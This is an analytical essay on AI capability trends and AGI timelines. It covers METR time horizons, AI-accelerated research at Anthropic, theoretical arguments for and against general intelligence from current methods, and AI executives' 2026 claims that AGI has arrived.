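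Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many evaluations designed by people the staff would have found useful, since it is unlikely to be all of them. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

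OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, gives success rates for coding agents on the company's own research tasks. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's estimates. The last two come from fitting METR's curve to those estimates, with each of the two groups of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
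| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam also estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine minutes.

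Agents' success depends on the type of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Naam argues that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. At 80% success, horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference arises because METR times professionals who are new to each project. By Naam's account, an expert in the field might need only a tenth as long, which would reduce the gaps to a factor of three or four. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, the trend in METR's horizon seems to be a poor guide to how soon people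 will be able to leave agents unsupervised.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 160 hours, ten times Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours. Reaching a 160-hour horizon would take about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), which is 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven.

The date is later if the required reliability is higher. The table starts in May 2026 and assumes that the curve keeps the shape it had for Mythos Preview.

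| Success rate on 160-hour tasks | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% | 5.3 | February 2028 | June 2029 |
| 99% | 10.0 | September 2029 | Early 2032 |

The choice of success rate matters more than the choice of doubling time. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but OpenAI's figures are a reason to doubt this for real work.

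These dates could also be too late. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was already 40 hours in September 2026 and horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach 160 hours at 50% success by about April 2027. Extrapolation has produced underestimates before. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a January 2026 forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had reached about half that by February.

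A system with a 160-hour horizon might still be unable to do a job for a month. METR measures the horizon on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a newcomer could do from written instructions. An employee also has to remember what a colleague mentioned weeks earlier. Many jobs also involve work that no program can score automatically, such as calming an angry customer or persuading another department to help.

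### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The extrapolation assumes a constant doubling time, but AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. If better systems bring the next ones sooner, the doubling time should shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction f of the time of the one before. Then n doublings take

T × (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

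With T = 4 and f = 0.9, the 3.3 doublings needed to reach a working month take 12 months instead of 13, while ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. Modest feedback therefore hardly affects forecasts for the next year but matters a lot after that. Taken literally, the formula implies an unlimited number of doublings within 40 months, so something would have to stop the process.

Companies report that AI does a large share of their research work. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. In the same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But humans had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed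 successfully.

None of these figures measures how much research has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

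As recently as August, Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up at less than twofold. The difference between the two statements is small. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

The twofold figure has several weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

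It is also hard to tell how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic's progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

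Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. Both numbers could still be right. If people became 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, they would be only about twice as fast overall. Even if that 55% took no time at all, they would be only 2.2 times as fast. A much larger speedup would require AI to take over the remaining work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

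A good tool can speed up research once and leave it at a new steady rate, so a doubled pace doesn't yet prove feedback, which requires the speed-up to keep growing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi traces estimates of Anthropic's research speed-up that rose within about six weeks from at least 1.5, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, to 1.7 and then METR's 1.9. He thinks a naive extrapolation leads to fully self-improving AI in less than a year. But METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included unreleased models, so the sequence doesn't show that research sped up over those weeks.

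In September's data, Epoch's record scores across the industry still lay close to a straight line. Strong feedback should bend that line upwards, although the effect might appear first in unreleased models. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further by default.

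The companies take the possibility seriously. Thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed that company's early-warning threshold by July.

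### Money, chips and power

Progress also depends on inputs that can't grow at the present rate for long. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eight times in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, but three years of eightfold growth from $100 billion would bring revenue to $51 trillion, more than two fifths of the world economy's current annual output.

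Using AI for research also costs money. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day in October 2026, up 62% from September. That figure uses customer prices, so OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, but each research agent also uses processors that could have run experiments or served customers.

Chip factories, data centres and power stations take years to build. METR saw no evidence that limits on computing power, data or algorithms would significantly hold back Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this finding because its view changed several times as it received more information. The finding also covers only one company and one year, and it may not apply to the industry as a whole, which can't get more chips and electricity by outbidding rivals as Anthropic might.

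The faster trend may also not last, because it began with a change in method. According to Epoch, the best non-reasoning models gained only 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. If the gains from reasoning run out and no one finds a replacement, progress could return to the slower rate. The five-point rule would then imply a doubling time of about ten months, and a 16-hour horizon would take 33 months to reach a working month, rather than 13.

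### How far there is to go

Predicting when AI will reach human level requires knowing both how fast it is improving and how far it has to go. The scale of Hendrycks and colleagues seems to measure the remaining distance, since it sets 100% at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57% about 29 months later. If scores kept rising at that rate, AI would reach 100% in early 2029.

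But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so the trend behind this date includes no progress in that domain. Exponential growth from zero stays at zero, and if that score doesn't change, the total can't exceed 90%.

Abilities that are present but weak can also delay the date. If an AI system's horizon in one domain is a hundredth of its horizon in software, that horizon must double 6.6 times to reach today's software level. Even if the domain improves as quickly as software has, this would take about two years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one.

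The trends support an early date for long software tasks much more strongly than for full coverage, which depends on whichever ability improves most slowly. That ability could still improve suddenly. The best ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, which a straight line through the launch scores would not have predicted.

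## Theoretical arguments about whether present methods can become general

Trends can't show whether AI systems will ever gain an ability they lack. Some researchers therefore base their arguments on how the systems work, or on what "general intelligence" means. Some of them conclude that AGI already exists, and others that present methods will never produce it.

The case that AGI is already here rebuts the view that AGI must be perfect, but not the view that it must have the basic abilities nearly all adults share. Critics of present methods have pointed out real weaknesses, but none of their arguments proves that these weaknesses are permanent.

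### The argument that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compare the language models of 2023 to ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the key property of being programmable for many purposes.

In their view, a system is narrow if it does only the tasks its engineers foresaw, even if it does hundreds. By this standard, Gato was narrow. A language model can attempt a new task that a user describes in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Since people can describe almost any information task in words, the range of tasks it can attempt is open-ended.

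Agüera y Arcas has since added that language is an "AGI-complete" task, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. To predict text well, a model has to learn about whatever the text describes, so mastering language brings other abilities with it. In people, language and reasoning are more separate, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between the two.

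The argument shows that a model can attempt almost any task, but not that it performs at a human level. Agüera y Arcas treats the level of performance as a separate matter and says that even the first, barely articulate language models were general. This use of "general" is coherent, but most definitions of AGI also require human-level performance.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks addressed performance in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*. Their argument, which Johnson summarises for the University of California, runs roughly as follows:

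1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No person masters every field or avoids all mistakes, so general intelligence can't require either.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. Leading language models hold conversations, win gold medals at olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields, which is more than we ask of a person.
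5. These models therefore have general intelligence.

The best reply is that although everyone fails at some tasks, there are many basic ones that almost everyone can do. Suppose there are 1,000 cognitive tasks, and every adult can do the 200 basic ones and about 50 of the other 800, which are specialised. A model that can do 700 of the specialised tasks and 150 of the basic ones would beat every adult on the total, 850 to about 250, but would still fail at 50 tasks that everyone can do. According to R&D World, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has acknowledged such gaps, saying that AI still struggles with "some very basic tasks that a human can do".

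But a person can lack some of the minimum abilities and still be intelligent. A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and doubts that such deficits rule out general intelligence. That seems right, but Chen and his co-authors start from a stricter definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and someone who can't form new memories doesn't meet it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, similarly objects that they shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

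If Chen and his co-authors are right, a model should fail everyday tasks about as often as a person does, and its failures should be scattered. If the floor reply is right, the model should keep failing whole kinds of task that nearly every adult can do. When ARC-AGI-3 came out the month after the *Nature* comment, the leading models did far worse on it than the average person, which was a serious problem for Chen and his co-authors' claim at the time. Astra's results in September removed this counterexample, but long-term memory is still a likely one.

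### Whether the right answers are enough

Some philosophers reject judging machines by behaviour alone. In another comment on Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table that contains a good reply to every possible message. It would pass any typed test, but no one would call it intelligent. No one could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 messages of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this, but thinks the example still shows that correct output doesn't prove intelligence.

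This objection gives no basis for predicting test results, because the imaginary table never fails a test. It also doesn't support the claim that AI can't perform several human-level tasks, because the table could perform any that involve only text.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make the related, testable argument that different processes can produce the same answers in familiar conditions and different answers elsewhere. In one study they cite, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. But when the evidence was mixed, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. They also cite medical models that stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, which suggests the models weren't using the information a doctor would need.

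Testers can check for this by removing or changing evidence and seeing whether a model's answer and confidence change as much as a person's would. Both studies date from 2025, so newer models might do better.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig sort such criticisms into prescriptive ones, which are requirements that a system work in a certain way whatever it can do, and empirical ones, which are predictions that a certain design won't succeed. The charge that models merely produce "statistical approximation" is prescriptive unless it comes with a prediction of failure, whereas the charge that they are brittle is empirical and can be settled by experiments.

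### LeCun's argument about planning

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now runs the startup AMI Labs, agrees with Agüera y Arcas that prediction is central to intelligence. But he thinks an intelligent system must predict the consequences of its own actions, which he believes language models can't do well.

A person moving a sofa through a doorway can imagine tilting it and foresee whether it will fit. LeCun calls the ability behind this a world model. If s_t is the state of the world at time t and a_t is a possible action, the model predicts the next state:

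s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

To plan, the system applies f repeatedly to imagined sequences of actions and picks one that leads to its goal. With six possible actions at each step, there are about 60 million sequences of ten actions, so it also needs a way to ignore unpromising ones.

In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that a pure language model produces one token after another instead of searching for a plan in this way. Developers fine-tune it on common questions, but the number of possible questions is unlimited, so some will always fall outside that training, and the model may answer those nonsensically.

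LeCun also doubts that predicting the next piece of data will teach a model about the physical world. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but images have too many possible versions for this. Even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 pixels has 2^400, or about 10^120. Most details of a video are also unpredictable. LeCun's alternative, called JEPA, learns a simplified representation that leaves out such details, and predicts that representation instead. Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

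LeCun's own concession is part of the best reply to his argument. He accepts that some systems generate many candidate answers and use another network to choose among them, which he calls a very primitive form of search. He does not consider these systems "pure" language models, so his argument doesn't rule out progress by adding search and other tools to a language model, as companies already do. Chen and his co-authors add that a world model requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. A network might learn to do this without a separate planning module.

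If LeCun is right, we should expect systems built on language models to act without foreseeing the results, especially in unfamiliar or noisy environments. He said in April that almost none of the current agents could predict the outcome of their actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). The failures on ARC-AGI-3 that spring fit this description.

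Astra then completed the games in fewer actions than most successful players, which would be very hard without predicting what its actions would do. But the result doesn't test LeCun's argument about the physical world, because the games take place on a small grid and follow fixed rules. On the Remote Labor Index, every model tested by July 2026 failed at playtesting a real-time game, as LeCun would expect.

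### Marcus's argument about unfamiliar cases

Gary Marcus argues that language models imitate patterns in their training data and become unreliable when a problem differs from those patterns. He has made versions of this argument since 1998. In an early example, a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it outputs 1110. Most people would infer the rule "copy the number" and answer 1111.

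When two rules fit the same examples, the data alone can't show which is right. A learner needs a built-in preference for certain rules, which researchers call an inductive bias. Marcus thinks neural networks have the wrong bias for much of human reasoning and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules.

A defender of language models can reply that broad training leaves fewer unfamiliar cases. A model that has read millions of examples of copying will copy 1111 correctly. It can also write and run a short program, which manipulates symbols by exact rules. If the program counts as part of the system, today's agents already have some of the machinery Marcus asked for, so either side can cite them as evidence.

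Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. Chen and his co-authors reply to such objections that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That is a fair point about skills for which data is plentiful, but it is less convincing for a new employee's first week, when there may be only one example of how the office handles a complaint.

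Researchers could test Marcus's argument with pairs of tasks that people find equally hard, one common on the internet and one newly invented. He would expect models to do much worse on the new task.

### Which predictions have held

Critics have often named specific things that language models couldn't do, and newer models have overturned several of these claims.

| Claim | What happened later |
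|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: a model trained on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | Overturned. Models answered such questions correctly by 2023 |
| Pinker, on GPT-3: no one uses it for emails or legal briefs, and larger versions will probably keep making similar blunders | Largely overturned for office work by the GDPval results |
| LeCun, April 2026: almost no agents can predict the results of their actions | Overturned for simple grid games by September, but not for the physical world |
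| Marcus, 2022: scaling won't solve the core problems | Partly held. Progress sped up with reasoning models, and models still invent facts |
| Marcus, since 1998: neural networks are unreliable outside their training data | Held for many models, though Astra learned unfamiliar games |

The psychologist Steven Pinker attributed GPT-3's blunders largely to its lack of a world model. LeCun described his table example in public, so later models could have learned the answer from their training data. Their success on it is therefore weak evidence that they gained the underlying ability.

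The broader predictions have done better, partly because they are hard to refute. Suppose a model answers 99.9% of everyday questions correctly. A critic who tries 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.999^3000). R&D World reports Marcus's examples of models that can't label an elephant or that draw five hands instead of three, but these examples don't show how often such failures occur. Critics would learn more by sealing a large set of questions in advance and predicting the failure rate.

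### The claimed proof that learning can't produce human-like AI

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that a neural network can approximate any function a computer can compute. But training may not be able to find a suitable network in a reasonable time. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that training can't do this for human-like cognition.

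They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. Using any learning method, she has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the subset that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If five of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and a program that succeeds 6% of the time is good enough. The margin over guessing, ε(n), may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Dr. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time.

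The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to decide, from examples labelled 0 or 1, whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no method can always solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

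If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat the coin flip would show that the labels were predictable, and a failure would suggest that they weren't. Her method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

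Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of D changes during the proof. D is first the distribution of human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on those examples. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

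To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then imply that no method can learn to classify the photographs, yet neural networks do this. It would even rule out learning whether a picture is brighter than average grey. Learning is feasible in these cases because the data has structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. Human behaviour has structure too. For example, chess players make only legal moves.

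People can carry out very complicated procedures, including some whose results are practically impossible to learn from inputs and outputs alone, and one might try to repair the proof by citing this ability. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such procedures, and the written steps would make them easier to learn. The training data may also contain code for them.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make her problem easier than the real one, so the real problem must be at least as hard. But requiring her method to work on every distribution makes her problem harder. Guerzhoy's objection therefore seems to defeat the proof as it stands. The objection doesn't show that human-like AI is feasible, and he doesn't claim that it does.

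The theorem describes how difficulty grows with n, so no single test score could contradict it. As a practical forecast, it suggests that learned systems should do hardly better than random guessing once situations become complex. Existing results count against this forecast. In one 2025 study that Johnson mentions, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human in 73% of text conversations, a higher rate than for the actual humans.

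In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a different argument that AGI is impossible, which is that human intelligence depends on complex systems no computer model can capture. They also stress that people act in non-ergodic environments, where past frequencies are not a reliable guide to the future. A standard reply is that a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain, but they dispute that principle. Even if they are right about simulation, AGI may not require it, since an aeroplane can fly without simulating a bird. People also have to cope with unpredictable environments without a perfect model of them. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, AI should keep failing in open-ended settings even as benchmark scores rise, so long trials in real workplaces would test their argument better than another benchmark.

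### Whether human intelligence is general

LeCun also objects to the term AGI. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that general intelligence doesn't exist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argues that people seem general to themselves because they rarely notice the problems they can't solve, though even the best chess player loses to a cheap computer.

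Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that no finite system can be best at everything, but argued that a brain can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought that people's invention of chess was impressive and mattered more than their imperfect play.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, respond in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that real people have limited time and memory. The number of possible problems supports their argument. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, so there are 2^1024, or about 10^308, rules that assign a yes or no to every combination. Nobody could learn more than a minute fraction of these rules in a lifetime.

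Similarly, the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. In Marcus's copying example, a preference for 1111 helps if the rule is to copy the number but hurts if the rule is to end every answer in 0. People learn quickly because their preferences suit the problems they usually face.

Hassabis and LeCun mostly use "general" in different senses. An AI that matched people across cognitive tasks would be AGI by the usual definition even if people are specialised, and LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in all domains. Fortune (2026) reports that both men doubt that large language models are the path to human-level intelligence.

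Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as a goal with the ability to learn important tasks quickly, including ones that people can't do. Their measure, the speed of adaptation, is close to Chollet's. If people are specialised, their advantage in learning should shrink when a task conflicts with what evolution prepared them for. Testers could create versions of the ARC-AGI-3 games in which objects stop existing when they leave the screen, or shapes don't affect each other when they touch, and see how much more practice people need. Even if people need much more, Hassabis could still be right that they would eventually learn the games.

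### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Some people argue that a system without a body can't have general intelligence. Chen and his co-authors reply that we would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who for years interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Whether this reply works depends on why the body is supposed to matter. If AGI must be able to do everything a person can do, a model without a robot fails by definition. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, notes that Chen and his co-authors define AGI by human tasks but dismiss motor skills as inessential. Definitions limited to cognitive tasks avoid most of this problem, though it isn't always clear where cognition ends, since a task like catching a ball involves prediction as well as movement.

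A body might instead be necessary for learning. LeCun describes babies of about eight months who repeatedly throw toys from a high chair and watch them fall. By ten months, they are fascinated by a balloon that floats. Hawking's case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but he grew up able to walk and handle objects, so it doesn't show that intelligence can develop without movement.

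Another possibility is that a learner needs only to act and see the results. Software can provide this without a body, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

These views lead to different predictions about how well models will answer practical questions, such as whether an open cup of soup will spill in a backpack during a bicycle ride. If learning requires a body, models trained only on text and video should keep failing new questions like this, and training the same models through robots should help. If the models do as well as people, they have acquired that knowledge without a body. They might still be unable to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, since that also takes physical skill. Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do poorly at what people find easy, suggests that this skill could take longer to develop than the ability to explain each step.

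## What AI developers expect and how earlier predictions fared

The people who run AI companies often predict when AGI will arrive. Most of those quoted below expect it by about 2030 or say it is already here, but they define it differently. Nearly all the well-known forecasts of human-level AI whose deadlines have passed were wrong.

### Who expects what

| Person | Date of statement | What the person forecast or claimed | When |
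|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI, meaning the full cognitive range of the human brain | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | AGI, without a definition | Already here |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI, a "gray, fuzzy thing" | Already here, in his personal view |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Before July 2026 | AI that surpasses human intelligence in most fields | By 2030 |
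| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Possibly as early as 2026 |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | April 2024 | AI more capable than all humans combined | By about 2029 |

Hassabis's forecast is the clearest because it has both a definition and a date. Earlier in 2026 he predicted AGI in three to five years, and he now predicts it in two to three, according to *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026). The midpoint of his range fell by 18 months, from four years to two and a half, but part of that drop is the time that passed between the two statements. If he made the first one in January, his expected date moved only about nine months earlier. Hunt gives no technical reason for the change.

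Altman's statements are harder to combine into one forecast. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", according to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026). The forecast for 2030 comes from Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* summarises a podcast interview from around July 2026 in which he judged AGI to be very close and GPT-5.6 to be near the threshold. Later in July he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Mint describes the singularity as the point where AI overtakes human intelligence and starts to improve too fast for people to predict or control. Taken literally, that point should come after AGI. Days before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term".

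Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". His forecast comes from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which says such AI could take much longer. Musk's forecast comes from *Маск*, a Russian news report by sia.ru. It says that in late 2026 he still expected AI and robots to far surpass everything people do, but that he stressed how much the timing matters to investors.

### The September 2026 declarations

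Brockman made his claim on 3 September, at the press briefing for Astra's launch. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Before closing the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," he suggested that people might later date the arrival of AGI to "about this model."

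OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* reports that he also said AGI isn't a sharp threshold that anyone can measure mathematically. The Swiss newspaper called this a convenient shift because no one can refute a feeling.

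By Blick's account, Brockman's reason for his view is that one system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, using the same software interfaces that people use. This is good evidence that one system can do several very different kinds of task, but it doesn't show how well Astra does everything else. Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra’yı duyurdu*, a Turkish report, quotes him as making the broader claim that Astra can do anything a person can do with a computer. That claim is closer to a test, but it seems too strong, since Astra scored only 41.4% on a set of office workflows in OpenAI's own launch post.

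Three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) and many other articles reported this as news. According to the Free Press Journal, Huang cited the rapid progress of OpenAI's models over four years. He gave no definition of AGI and no further evidence, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) points out, so readers have nothing specific to check.

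In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published on launch day, Gary Marcus called the model impressive and its ARC-AGI-3 result "great", but not proof of AGI. He thought the key question was how robust its new abilities were, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra had written itself compact symbolic notes on the state of each level and what each control did. Marcus felt vindicated by this, because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. According to Expansión, he later added that people who declare AGI without first defining it muddy the debate.

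On 3 September he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Within days, he credited Astra with one or two of them.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, had been using Astra for his own work. He told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. This is a demanding test of AGI, because most definitions only require a system to match ordinary or skilled adults. An AI that could do everything an expert like Goertzel can, but faster, would easily meet them.

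Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, questioned OpenAI's published figures rather than the definition. OpenAI changed some of these figures after the launch. For example, it cut Astra's reported rate of invented answers from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back, according to Live Science. Reuel and Hardy attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with slightly different settings to find the highest score.

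An advance draft listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the live page listed 99.9%. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's results, the first at maximum reasoning effort and the second at a lower setting, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the higher of two real scores. The brief change in the rate of invented answers is harder to explain.

### What Brockman and Huang said in the spring

Both men had made weaker statements a few months earlier. Brockman said in spring 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on whether AI had reached AGI, according to R&D World. He expected AGI "within the next couple years" and thought it would still be uneven but would have a minimum level of competence at almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

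If Astra is AGI by that standard, Brockman was too cautious in the spring, because the remaining 20 to 30% took months instead of years. But he may have changed the standard. In the spring he required a minimum level across nearly all computer tasks, a test that depends on a system's worst results, while in September he argued from the range of things Astra does well. No one can check whether 75% was right, because progress toward AGI has no unit of measurement.

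Huang based his earlier claim on a much easier test. In an interview released on 22 March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked when AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that he had in mind an AI agent that launches a social app, which people use for a couple of months before it "kind of dies away". Huang put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero.

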